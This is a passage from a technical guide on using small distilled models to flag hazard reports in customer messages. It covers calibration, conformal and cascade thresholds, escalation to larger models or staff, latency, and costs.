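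Calibration errors can also depend on how the developer poses the question. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities were accurate when it chose among options, slightly too low on single yes/no questions, and too high when it judged many possible labels for one text. Choosing new thresholds on training data helped in some cases. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 raised F1 from 0.717 to 0.833 for detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's rules. A new threshold didn't help at all for void contract clauses, because Jev ranked the clauses too poorly.

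### When the base rate shifts

A calibrated student can become miscalibrated when the base rate changes. If a faulty product raises the share of hazard reports from 1% to 3%, a message that used to have a 0.2% chance of reporting a hazard now has a higher chance, even though its wording is the same. The correction for extra hazards in the training set works here too, with the new base rate as the real share and the old one as the share in training. It multiplies the odds by 3.06, so a probability of 0.002 becomes 0.006, which is above the threshold of 0.005. Lowering the threshold to about 0.0016 instead has the same effect.

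As before, the correction works only if the extra hazards resemble ordinary ones, which they don't when a single faulty product causes them. If all the extra reports concern one kettle, messages about that kettle need a much larger correction and messages about lamps need none. The company should then estimate a separate base rate for the kettle.

The company can estimate the new rate by labelling fresh messages. Staff who read 2,000 random messages would find about 20 hazards at the old rate and 60 at the new one. Another method needs no labels. It takes the student's average probability on recent messages as the new base rate, corrects every output, averages again, and repeats until the estimate settles. When Guo and colleagues tried this on Jev, the typical F1 fell from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Choosing a threshold with ten labelled cases raised it from 0.706 to 0.793, but most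 of that gain came from benchmarks whose labels nobody had validated. On the validated ones, the ten-label threshold did slightly worse than a threshold of 0.5. Ten hazard messages would be too few to set the company's threshold reliably, because one badly chosen example can move it a long way.

### Holding the miss rate below a target

Some companies would rather promise to miss no more than 5% of hazards than put a price on each one. The obvious method is to pick the highest threshold that misses 5% of a set of labelled hazards. Li tested this by choosing thresholds on a random half of the cases and measuring misses on the other half, 500 times. The typical miss rate was close to 5%, but about half of the splits exceeded 5%. The 95th percentile of the miss rate was 6–8% with 800 true cases in total, and 10–17% with 100 to 200. An early version of the study chose and tested its thresholds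 on the same cases, which makes the target look certain to be met.

Conformal methods replace the rough 5% cut with one that has a proof. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied one to cameras that look for fires, and it carries over directly to hazard reports. The company collects n hazard reports that the student hasn't trained on and sorts them by the student's probability. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these probabilities, where

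k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 300 reports and a target of 5%, k is 15. If a new hazard report comes from the same source as the 300, it is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the ranking. Its chance of falling below the 15th-lowest is therefore at most 15/301, just under 5%. The proof uses only the order of the probabilities, so they don't have to be accurate. With fewer than 19 hazards, k is zero, so the company has to flag everything.

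On the fire cameras, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and another missed 8.4%. The conformal thresholds kept the average miss rate just below 5% for both, with false-alarm rates of 1.2–3.0%. Targeting a 1% miss rate raised the false-alarm rates to 6.7–21.9%. Some images with tiny or distant fires scored zero, so only a threshold that flags every image can catch them.

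The guarantee holds only on average over the samples of 300 reports that the company might have collected. For any one sample, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold has a little under a 50% chance of exceeding 5%, which fits Li's result. To be 95% sure of staying below 5%, the company would need to set the threshold at the ninth-lowest probability instead of the fifteenth, which would cause more false alarms.

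The guarantee also applies to hazards as a whole, not to each type. With the 5% target, Sandireddy found that the detectors missed only 0.4–0.8% of images showing both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of those showing smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. A student model could likewise meet the company's target while missing most blackened plugs. If that fault matters, it needs its own threshold and sample of reports.

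Bista and colleagues used the same method to limit false alarms, setting the threshold from 2,000 harmless emails. Claude's false-alarm rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails it caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. The method guarantees a limit only on false alarms, so the share of bad emails caught depends on how well the model ranks them above harmless ones.

A third quantity to control is the share of hazards among the messages the company leaves unflagged. Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of keeping it below a target with nine models, six of them decision models, on six datasets and at six targets:

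| Method | Settings in which the test result exceeded the target |
| --- | --- |
| Set the threshold equal to the target, trusting the probabilities | 42.0% |
| Choose the threshold that meets the target on labelled data | 51.7% |
| Learn Then Test | 7.8% |

Learn Then Test tries thresholds in a fixed order and accepts one only if so few misses would be unlikely when the true share of misses among unflagged cases is above the target. It is safer partly because it often returns no threshold; it found an acceptable one in only 153 of 282 settings. In these datasets, 44–67% of cases were positive. At the company's base rate, a student that never flags anything would meet a 5% target while missing every hazard, because only 1% of its unflagged messages would be hazards. To match the teacher, the target would have to be about 0.05%. Showing with 90% confidence that a student meets that target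 would take about 4,600 labelled unflagged messages, even if none of them were misses.

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. For conformal thresholds, this assumption is called exchangeability, which means that the order in which the old and new cases arrived carries no information. A change in the hazards breaks a miss-rate guarantee, but a change in the base rate alone doesn't, because the threshold depends only on hazards. Bista and colleagues show that if the old and new distributions differ by at most ε, the error rate can rise from α to at most α + ε. If 3% of next month's hazard reports describe swollen power banks, which the company has never sold before, and the rest are like the old ones, a 5% target could turn into nearly 8%. The company can't use the formula to detect this change, because ε is unknown until someone finds the new reports.

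## Passing uncertain cases to a larger model or a person

With a single threshold, the software has to flag or dismiss every message, including those the student can hardly classify. With two, it can flag messages that score above the upper threshold, dismiss those that score below the lower one, and pass the rest to a larger model or a person.

### From Chow's rule to cascades

Chow analysed this trade-off between errors and rejected cases in 1970. Passing a case on makes sense when deciding it now has a higher expected loss than escalating it. Using the earlier ratio, suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed hazard 200 and an escalation 0.1, and that whoever receives the message always gets it right. If the hazard probability is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for flagging and 200p for dismissing. Escalating has a lower expected loss than either when p is between 0.0005 and 0.9,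 so the software would escalate the lamp message (0.55) and flag the kettle message (0.93).

Now suppose the teacher decides the escalated cases and makes its usual errors, missing 5% of hazards and flagging 1% of harmless messages. Escalating then costs

0.1 + 0.05 × 200p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

and is cheapest only when p is between about 0.0006 and 0.08. The upper threshold drops so far because the teacher can overrule a correct suspicion. At these costs, the company should flag the lamp message directly instead of risking a 5% chance that the teacher dismisses a real hazard.

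According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow's analysis assumes the true probabilities are known, which they rarely are. The paper cites work by Fumera and others showing that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off, and that separate thresholds for each class can help.

*System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) names two later developments, learned deferral and cascades. In learned deferral, a model learns from examples when to hand a decision to another decision maker. If the teacher is good at long messages but poor at slang, the model could learn to send long messages to the teacher and slang to a person. A cascade is a chain of increasingly expensive models, each of which passes the cases it is unsure of to the next. Bailo cites a cascade in which a small language model passed about 15% of its decisions to a large one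 and matched the large model in two simulated environments.

### The hazard example

Suppose the hazard student escalates 50,000 of the million messages, including 1,000 hazards. It flags 8,600 of the other hazards and dismisses 400. The total number of misses depends on how many of the escalated hazards the teacher catches:

| Student's decision | Hazards | Missed if the teacher catches 95% of escalated hazards | Missed if it catches 80% |
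| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | 8,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismiss | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Escalate | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 600 |

The teacher would miss 500 hazards if it read every message. The cascade misses fewer only if the teacher catches more than 90% of the escalated hazards. The teacher's usual rate of 95% is probably too optimistic here, because messages that are hard for the student are often hard for the teacher too.

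The 95% case also requires the student to flag hazards that its own teacher misses. Escalated messages get the teacher's answer either way, so the cascade can differ from the teacher alone only on the messages that the student keeps. If the teacher misses only 50 of the escalated hazards, it must miss 450 of the other 9,000. The student dismisses only 400 of those 9,000, so it must flag at least 50 that the teacher misses. That can happen when the teacher's errors are random, as with the smoking plugs, but not when the teacher consistently overlooks a type of hazard.

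### Whether the student is unsure in the right places

Escalation helps only if the student is less confident when it is wrong. This is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Bailo had small decision models choose commands in the video game Doom and passed the least confident 30% of their decisions to a reasoning model. Models with a higher AUROC tended to gain more from this than from passing on a random 30% (rank correlation 0.87). Neither accuracy nor calibration predicted AUROC well. Five models that were right 54–60% of the time had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.89, and the two best-calibrated untrained models ranked only in the middle on AUROC.

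A cascade therefore needs more than good calibration, and Roitman goes too far in writing that its viability "rests entirely on the System 1 model's calibration quality". The same guide describes a counterexample, CLM-8B, which judged other models' answers. Temperature scaling brought its calibration error to 6.2% or less on every benchmark, but the model was often barely better than guessing, and its cascade still had to escalate at least 92% of cases.

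A model can also have a high AUROC because it is more confident in the kinds of situation it handles well. The model with the highest AUROC in Bailo's test, a version of Laya, was confident about fights and doors, which it handled well, and unsure about exits and items, which it handled badly. Within any one kind of situation, though, its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). A hazard student like this would escalate many messages about power banks but would still confidently dismiss an occasional message about a kettle fire.

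Confidence thresholds can miss rare targets. A message with a hazard probability of 0.02 has a 98% confidence in "no hazard", so a rule that escalates everything below 90% confidence would not escalate it. Roitman's sample code for a three-way rule has a related problem. It accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.85, sends those at or below 0.30 to a person, and gives the rest to a larger model. The top probability on a yes/no question is never below 0.5, so if that is the confidence used, no case will reach a person. The company should set its thresholds on the hazard probability instead.

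### What cascades have achieved

Li let Laya answer when its confidence was at least 0.9 and sent all other cases to Jev. Laya answered 41.7% of the cases, but overall accuracy fell to 70.7%, from 76.7% for Jev alone. The whole loss comes from the cases Laya answered, where Jev would have been right about 14 more times per hundred. This is unsurprising because Laya is often wrong when its confidence is high.

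Other pairs of models have done better. *Intern-Decision* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter decision model that passed 42 of 111 hard questions to a larger model, Atria-Dawn-Preview. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had Jev choose the better of two replies and pass uncertain choices to GPT-6 Astra. They showed Jev each pair of replies in both orders and combined the results.

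| Cascade | Cases | Escalated | Accuracy relative to the larger model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laya, then Jev | 2,100 agent decisions | 58.3% | −6.0 points |
| Intern-Decision-4B, then Atria-Dawn-Preview | 111 hard questions | 37.8% | −1.8 points |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | 1,610 pairs of replies | 31% | +0.9 points |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra | 570 pairs from two new sources | 74% | no difference |

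The Jev cascade worked because Jev was unsure mainly where GPT-6 was better. In a larger set of 4,850 cases, the two were about equally accurate when Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 (94.7% and 94.4%). On the rest, GPT-6 was more accurate (75.0%, compared with 67.7% for Jev). The cascade also escalated more often when the questions were harder for Jev, as the last row shows.

Rao and Callison-Burch got much less from escalation. When Jev passed uncertain rubric judgements to inexpensive language models, the cascade was less accurate than the best single judge on six of nine sets, by up to 7.3 points. Even when they chose the thresholds on the test data, the largest gain under any setup with these models was 2.7 points. This was mainly because the models made the same errors. In one especially bad case, where a cascade that started with Perplexity's Decider judged learners' essays, the second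 model, Gemini, was right on 52.8% of the judgements that the Decider got right but on only 9.4% of those it got wrong.

The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks do. GPT-6's advantage over Jev was largest in code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where reasoning helps a lot. Rubric judgements may depend more on the raters' unwritten conventions, which reasoning can't supply. Deciding whether a lamp that "gets rather warm" counts as a hazard is more like a rubric judgement. For such messages, the second stage will help most if it has information the student lacks, such as the product's fault history or the customer's answer to a follow-up question.

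Escalating more cases can reduce accuracy, since the second model will get some cases wrong that the first got right. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), accuracy on three types of false statement was highest when the first model passed 20–30% of cases to the second. On a fourth type, escalation made the results worse at every rate tested.

### Reasoning as the second stage

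The second stage can also be the same model with more computation. Geuter and colleagues offer this as an option in Jeff 1.1, the decision models they trained on DecisionBank:

1. If the top probability is below a threshold for that type of question, the original language model, without the LoRA correction, writes up to 512 tokens of reasoning.
2. The decision model reads the question again, together with the reasoning, and produces a second set of probabilities.
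3. The software averages the logarithms of the two sets and rescales the result.

If the lamp message scored 0.55 at first and 0.85 after reasoning, the combined hazard probability would be 0.72, before a final temperature adjustment.

The largest model's score on OpenDecisions rose from 89.0 to 92.5 when 16.5% of questions triggered reasoning, and to 94.1 when half did. Reasoning on the first sixth of the questions therefore raised the score more than twice as much as reasoning on the next third. In a timing test with a similar setting, the median time per decision rose only from 44 to 51 milliseconds, but a tenth of decisions took more than 2.5 seconds.

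Smaller models benefit less from reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points with reasoning on 20% of questions, while the 31-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points with reasoning on 15.5%. A small encoder can't write reasoning, so a hazard student built on one needs a separate model as its second stage.

Geuter and colleagues call a fixed confidence threshold primitive because it also triggers reasoning on questions whose correct answer is uncertain. Their software moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is closer, possibly because the public benchmark JevBench counts yes/no answers in that range as wrong. A company whose three-way rule escalated only probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore never escalate anything. The lamp message, for example, would come out at 0.801.

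### A guarantee for the answers a cascade keeps

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a cascade of models that chooses the better of two texts. The user sets a target, such as agreeing with people on at least 90% of the cases the cascade answers, and the method gives a statistical guarantee of meeting it. If no model in the cascade is confident enough, it gives no answer.

The method sets each model's threshold much as Learn Then Test does. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it as long as an upper bound on the rate of disagreement with people stays within the target. It calculates this bound from a few hundred labelled cases. With 100 cases above the threshold and a target of at most 10% disagreement, a threshold passes only if there are five or fewer disagreements. The chosen thresholds are guaranteed to meet the target with a probability of at least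 90%, or another level the user sets.

The models' own probabilities were overconfident. To measure confidence, the researchers instead prompted a model up to five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, and averaged the probabilities.

A cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged summaries with a target of 90% agreement with people. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but answered only 55.7% of the cases. On conversations with chatbots, it met a target of 85% in 91.0% of splits and answered 63.2% of the cases. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all the conversations.

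Like the guarantees for single thresholds, this one assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by setting the thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and testing them on replies from another. The cascade still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. That is encouraging, but switching to new chatbots that answer similar questions is a milder change than a product failing in a new way.

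The method is hard to apply directly to hazard reports. Because hazards are rare, a student model that never flags anything would meet the agreement target, so the company would need a separate target for dismissed messages. The cascade also leaves many cases unanswered. If it answered 55.7% of the company's messages, staff would have to read the other 443,000 each month.

### Errors made with confidence

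None of these schemes escalates a case when the small model is confident but wrong. In the hazard example, the teacher never receives the 400 dismissed hazards, so even a perfect teacher would leave 400 misses.

Confident errors are more common with some models and inputs than with others. When Li and colleagues gave Jev each pair of replies once, 12–21% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, depending on the benchmark. On a benchmark that varies the style of the replies, Jev's error rate at that confidence was 1.5% when the better reply was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse reply was more elaborate.

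Escalating these cases to a larger model might not help much either. Jev gave its answer a probability of 1 in 2,332 cases. About 50 of those answers didn't match the labels, though some of those labels were probably wrong. GPT-6 and Jev were both right or both wrong in all but two of the 2,332 cases.

To find confident errors, the company needs a signal other than the student's own probability. The simplest is a random audit, in which staff read a sample of dismissed messages. Suppose the student also flags 10,000 harmless messages, which leaves about 931,000 dismissed. Staff who read 5,000 of these would find about two hazards, and even if they found none, as many as 560 could remain. Audits can therefore help the company estimate how many hazards the student misses and discover types nobody was looking for, but they recover very few individual reports.

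A second small model can search all the dismissed messages. If it caught 100 of the 400 hazards and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages, it would add about 9,400 escalations, or 94 for each hazard found. It can catch hazards the first model missed only if it makes different errors. Using a model from a different vendor isn't enough to ensure this, as the results from Rao and Callison-Burch show. A model trained on staff labels and injury records, without any of the teacher's answers, is more likely to make different errors.

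Rules can escalate certain messages whatever probability the student assigns, such as those that mention an injury or concern a product under investigation. Rules take little compute and are easy to explain, but they cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and a broad rule, such as one that matches the word "smoke", can fill the queue with harmless messages about smoke-grey kettles. Rules can also use events outside the message. Bailo's game-playing system called the reasoning model when the player had barely moved for five seconds or when three of the last six commands had failed. The company could similarly escalate when a customer writes a second time about the same fault or when complaints about one product suddenly rise.

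Software can also escalate unfamiliar messages. It compares the network's internal summary of each message with those of the training messages and picks the ones furthest from any of them. Escalating the most unusual 1% would send on up to 10,000 more messages a month, most of them harmless. This might catch the power bank that "has puffed up like a pillow", but it would miss "the plug has gone black" if the training set contained fifty similar messages that the teacher had mislabelled as harmless.

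### People as the last stage

People can ask the customer questions and notice things the policy doesn't cover, but they are slow. At 30 seconds each, reading 50,000 escalated messages a month takes 417 hours, which is full-time work for two or three employees. Most companies will therefore let the larger model decide first and give staff only the messages it flags or can't settle.

A small shortage of staff soon causes long delays. If 50,000 messages arrive each month and staff can read 45,000, the backlog after one month is 5,000, more than three days' work. A customer with a smoking kettle shouldn't have to wait that long, so staff should read the messages with the highest hazard probabilities first. The company should also decide in advance what to do when the queue is full. Raising the lower threshold clears the queue but dismisses more hazards unread.

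Cases that are hard for models are often hard for people too. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge the same pairs of chatbot replies. On average, 90% of them chose the majority answer on pairs the cascade had answered, compared with 82% on pairs it had not. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a team member who didn't know either model's answer reviewed cases on which Jev and GPT-6 disagreed. The review was indecisive on 7 of 29 cases from one benchmark and 11 of 69 from another. A single reviewer's answer to a difficult message is therefore not always reliable, and the most serious of these messages deserve a second reader.

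Reviewers may also defer to a score on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias. If a message is labeled "hazard probability 0.03", the reviewer has a reason to skim it. Since only 2% of the escalated messages report hazards, skimming will almost always seem harmless. But the reviewer is there to catch the student's errors, and a reviewer who follows the score will miss them.

The company can measure this effect among its own staff by adding known hazards with low scores to the queue, hiding the score on a random half of them, and comparing how many the reviewers miss in each half. With about 140 hazards per half, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 15%. If the score influences reviewers, the software can show it only after they have recorded their own answer.

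## What is saved in time and money

Answering in a single pass saves most of the time, and running a smaller model saves most of the money. The hazard company cares mainly about the money. Its staff won't open a message within seconds of its arrival, so it hardly matters whether a model judges it in two seconds or thirty milliseconds. Speed matters more when a customer is waiting for a page to load, or when a program can't continue without the answer.

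### Where the time goes

The wait for a language model's answer has four parts:

wait = queue + network travel + reading the input + (output tokens × time per token)

A single pass removes only the last part. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna both ways, which gives a rough idea of the time saved. The median request took 1,276 milliseconds when the model wrote its answers, using about 40 tokens each, and 140 milliseconds through OpenAI's Decisions API, which runs the same model but returns probabilities. If nothing else differed between the two services, each token took about 28 milliseconds. The cost fell much less, from $0.143 to $0.111 per thousand requests, and accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6%.

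Long messages take longer to read, but one request can include several questions about the same message. *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions* (Witteveen, 2026) describes SemIf, an open project that reads option probabilities from an untrained 4-billion-parameter model. SemIf answered 21 questions in about one second, while generating written answers took more than five seconds. The two methods gave the same answer to 18 of the 21 questions.

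Network travel can take longer than the model's own computation. Li measured a median response time for Jev of 325 milliseconds from one location and 83 from another. If Jev's computation took the same time in both tests, the slower connection added 242 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues got 321 milliseconds for Jev, and Allahyar and colleagues list 196. Google's figures for Gemini Decision 1, which Choi and Yu (2026) announced on 11 November in *Gemini Decisions API*, also suggest that the network accounts for much of the wait. According to TrustList's *Gemini Decision 1*, the model computes for 50–100 milliseconds, but the caller waits 150–250.

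A student on the company's own hardware avoids most of the network delay, but its speed depends on that hardware. Laya took 31 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 200 on a laptop processor. An early version of Li's study reported that Laya was about ten times as fast as Jev, but this was true only when Laya ran on the graphics processor and Jev was reached over the slower connection. On the laptop processor, Laya took more than twice as long as Jev did over the faster connection.

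Queues form when messages arrive faster than the machine can process them, even briefly. If messages arrive at random, each takes S milliseconds and the machine is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait in the queue is

S · ρ / [2(1 − ρ)]

With S = 31, this is 16 milliseconds when the machine is busy half the time and 295 milliseconds when it is busy 95% of the time. A million messages would keep Laya's graphics processor busy for less than nine hours a month, so the queue would usually be empty. If a product recall brought a normal day's 33,000 messages in one hour, about nine would arrive every second. The graphics processor could keep up, but the laptop processor, which handles five a second, would fall further behind throughout the hour.

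### The slowest requests

A median doesn't show how long the slowest requests take, and those are the ones that miss a deadline. In *Speed Without Sacrifice*, Zagyva, Stergiadis and colleagues (2025) sent hotel searches to GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt. The median response took just under a second, but one in a hundred took more than 11.6 seconds. In one of Li's tests, the language model reviewed requests in batches of six. The median batch took 4.1 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 33.8 seconds.

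Delays become more common when one action depends on several answers. If a page needs 20 decisions at once, and each has an independent 1% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one delays the page is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Escalation also makes some responses slow, because escalated messages have to wait for both models. The company should therefore time the whole system from where its software runs, using real messages at the busiest hour. It needs several thousand requests to estimate the 99th percentile of response time, because in a test of 1,000 that figure depends on the ten slowest.

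### How much speed a smaller model buys

The GLiDE models from Allahyar and colleagues show how speed and general ability change with size. The scores are from the Decision Index, and the times are medians on one graphics processor:

| Parameters | Median time | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 billion | 122 ms | 73.37 |
| 9 billion | 86 ms | 62.48 |
| 2 billion | 37 ms | 43.72 |
| 0.8 billion | 37 ms | 36.36 |
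| 0.4 billion | 18 ms | 33.84 |

The smallest model has about a seventieth of the largest one's parameters but is only seven times as fast. Going from 2 billion to 0.8 billion parameters saves no time, probably because the number of layers and fixed overheads matter more at that size. Some of the largest model's running time is avoidable, because it runs 24 of its 64 layers twice. An earlier version that ran each layer once took 93 milliseconds and scored 71.52.

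These general scores are a poor guide to how large a student model must be for a narrow task. Witteveen reports that LinkedIn trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on a detailed product policy, distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and then distilled that into one with 0.6 billion. The smallest model now serves live traffic in LinkedIn's recommendation systems, although general models of about that size score in the thirties on the index.

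### Search filters at Booking.com

The travel site Booking.com has published unusually detailed figures for a distilled model it uses in production for Smart Filters, a feature that turns a typed request, such as "a cheap hotel with a pool near the centre", into search filters. Zagyva and colleagues, who work at Booking.com and Amazon, trained a 70-billion-parameter teacher on examples labelled by people. The teacher then labelled 17,000 more in about ten hours, and a 1.1-billion-parameter student trained on both sets for two hours.

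| Model | F1 | Median | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 89.1 | 669 ms | 2,502 ms |
| Student, human labels only | 85.8 | 89 ms | 406 ms |
| Student, human and teacher labels | 88.8 | 138 ms | 416 ms |
| Student with both sets of labels and Medusa | 88.0 | 73 ms | 162 ms |

The teacher's labels closed most of the gap in quality. Medusa adds small layers that guess several of the next tokens at once, so the student needs fewer passes to write its answer. With Medusa, the student's slowest 1% of requests ran about 15 times as fast as the teacher's. All these figures come from tests at one request per second, so they don't show performance under heavier traffic.

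This student still generates about 30 tokens per request because it must extract place names and prices as well as choose from lists. A hazard student doesn't need to generate any text, so it would gain nothing from Medusa.

The savings in money are less clear. *Speeding up language models for travel applications* (van der Maas, 2026), Amazon's account of the project, says the cost fell to less than a third. The closest match in the 2025 paper is a fall from $3.48 to $1.10 per million output tokens, but that is the saving from adding Medusa to a student that writes hotel descriptions, not from using a student instead of the teacher.

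### What a million decisions cost

Providers of decision models usually charge only for input. Li's requests to Jev averaged 759 tokens, which at $0.042 per million tokens comes to about $32 per million decisions. The table uses the same length for other services, so the amounts are rough. The prices come from TrustList, EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026), the French company Mistral's price list, and Willison, who lists Google's Gemini 4 prices from December 2026. For the Gemini 4 language models, the last column includes 40 tokens of output.

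| Service | Price per million input tokens | Cost of a million decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity's two decision models | $0.01 and $0.02 | $8 and $15 |
| Mistral's 8-billion-parameter classifier, trained by the customer | $0.04 | $30, plus $2 a month for storage |
| Jev | $0.042 | $32 |
| Gemini Decision 1 | $0.10 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $1,440 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4.00 | $3,840 |

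Google charges for the input to Gemini Decision 1 once per request, and each request can include up to 1,000 questions about that input. A company that asks ten questions about each message would therefore pay little more than if it asked only one.

A company that runs its own student pays for hardware instead. Chen and colleagues measured 12 GPU-seconds per thousand requests for Laya, or a little over three hours for a million. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $10. But if the company rents the GPU all month to answer messages as they arrive, it would pay $2,160, almost all of it for idle time. At this volume, it should process messages in batches, share the GPU with other work, or use an ordinary server, since even Li's laptop processor would need only 56 hours a month.

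Making the teacher cheaper may be easier than replacing it. If each request to Gemini 4 Carbon contains a 2,000-token policy and a 60-token message, and each answer takes 40 tokens, a million messages would cost $9,040. The policy is the same every time, and Google charges $0.20 per million tokens for input it has stored from earlier requests. That discount lowers the bill to $1,440. If the model can also answer in one token without reasoning first, the bill falls to $660.

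### A screen in front of a larger model

In some systems the small model is only a screen that clears easy cases, so that a larger model has fewer to review. If a screening call costs s, a review costs r, and the screen avoids a share f of the review costs, the total per case is s + (1 − f)r. This is less than r only if

f > s / r

The first version of Li's safety-review study overstated the saving by leaving out Jev's own charges, which is an easy mistake to make. In the test, Jev cleared requests that looked harmless, and a language model reviewed the rest. At a threshold of 0.1, Jev cleared 34.4% of requests, and the study reported a saving of 23.9%. The saving was lower than 34.4% presumably because the cleared requests were shorter than average. Jev's charges came to about 20% of the cost of reviewing every request with the language model, and including them reduced the saving to 4.3%.

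| Jev's threshold | Requests spared | Change in total cost | Harmful requests missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screen | 0% | – | 11.6% |
| 0.05 | 24.8% | +4.7% | 11.6% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | −4.3% | 11.6% |
| 0.2 | 41.1% | −12.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 46.7% | −19.1% | 15.1% |

The larger savings came with more missed requests. At a threshold of 0.1 the miss rate did not change, but that result is optimistic because Li chose the threshold on the same cases used to measure it. On held-out halves, the screen added at least one miss in 47% of splits. Its more reliable benefit was speed, since it released over a third of requests in about 0.3 seconds instead of several seconds.

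The screen saved so little because the reviewer cost only $72 per million requests. A screen that costs $50 per million requests pays for itself in front of a $2,000 teacher once it avoids 2.5% of the teacher's costs.

The base rate sets a second limit on savings. Li tested screens for a system that looks up passages and has a language model answer questions from them. The screen was meant to skip the language model when the passage was irrelevant. Since 58% of the test passages were irrelevant, even a perfect screen could have avoided only 58% of the calls. With thresholds that wrongly skipped 5% of the useful passages, Jev avoided about 20% of the calls and Laya 8%. Li chose the mix of passages, and in a system whose searches fail only 10% of the time, a screen could avoid at most 10% of the calls.

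Li also tested realistic sets of five search results. Both models identified fewer than 40% of the sets that contained no answer, so Li recommends using such a screen to trigger another search rather than to skip the answer. The hazard company has a much more favourable base rate. Because 99% of its messages are harmless, a screen could in principle clear nearly all of them.

### When the student repays its cost

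Suppose the teacher costs $2 per thousand decisions and the student $0.05, the student escalates 5% of messages to the teacher, and building it costs $20,000. All four numbers are invented, though the first two are close to current prices. A thousand messages then cost

$0.05 + 0.05 × $2 = $0.15

which saves $1.85 compared with using the teacher for everything. The student has repaid its cost after 20,000 / 1.85 ≈ 10,800 thousand messages, or 10.8 million. At a million messages a month, this takes about 11 months. At a hundred million a month, it takes about three days.

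Computing is a small part of the $20,000. At these prices, having the teacher label 200,000 messages would cost $400. Mistral charges $1 per million training tokens, so training the student once on all the messages would cost $20 if they average 100 tokens each. The rest pays for people to write the policy, check labels, build the test sets and connect the student to the company's software.

Some of that work is ongoing, because the company has to label fresh messages, repeat the tests and retrain the student when products change. If this costs $1,000 a month, the monthly saving on a million messages falls from $1,850 to $850, and the payback time rises from 11 months to almost two years. Below about 540,000 messages a month, the student would never repay its cost. At a hundred million, the extra $1,000 makes almost no difference. The calculation slightly understates the saving, since the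 company would have to keep testing the teacher too.

Staff time can cost more than either model. If reading a flagged message takes 30 seconds and an hour of staff time costs $30, each flag costs $0.25. The teacher's 19,400 flags then cost $4,850 a month to read, more than twice the $2,000 for the teacher. If the student's system flagged 2% of harmless messages instead of 1%, staff would have 9,900 more to read, which would cost $2,475 a month, more than the $1,850 saved by replacing the teacher.

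If a rented decision model is accurate enough, the student's cost should also be compared with the rental price. Chen and colleagues paid $0.052 per thousand requests for Jev, or $52 for a million. At a million messages a month, even a student that cost nothing to run or maintain would take 32 years to repay $20,000, so the hazard company would need a reason other than price to build its own. At a hundred million messages a month, the student would repay that sum in less than four months.

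## When the model may decide where errors are serious

A missed hazard report does little damage if an employee reads the message an hour later, but it can do a lot if nobody reads it. So how good the student model has to be depends on what happens after it answers. The table lists four roles, from least to most risky, with the evidence a company should demand for each.

| Role | Bound to show | Slices to test | Fallback | What to log | Who answers for it |
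| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising a person | staff miss no more hazards with the score than without it | hazards with low scores | hide the score | score and the reader's decision | the reader |
| Sorting work that people will still see | few hazards wait too long | languages, long messages | answer the oldest messages first | score and waiting time | the head of customer service |
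| Deciding alone, errors can be undone | misses and false alarms, each below a set limit | the same, plus products and customer groups | staff reverse the action or switch the model off | message, score, threshold, model version, action, reversals | a manager who can switch it off |
| Deciding alone, errors can't be undone | misses below a limit derived from the harm | every known type of fault | an independent check that can stop the action | all of the above, plus the result of the check | the executive who accepted the risk in writing |

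### The hazard student in each role

As an adviser, the student shows its probability beside a message that an employee is reading anyway. The relevant miss rate is that of the employee using the score, because people may defer to it. Reading a million messages a month at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, so the company could use the student this way only for a small stream of messages, such as those about warranty returns.

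As a sorter, the student decides which messages staff answer first. Its errors can delay answers to messages about hazards, so the company should measure how long those messages wait. If staff clear the queue in three days, a badly scored hazard message waits three days, and a rule that moves every message to the front after two days would shorten that wait. If staff start regularly leaving the last tenth of the queue unread, the student's scores alone determine which messages are dismissed, even if nobody decided to give it that role.

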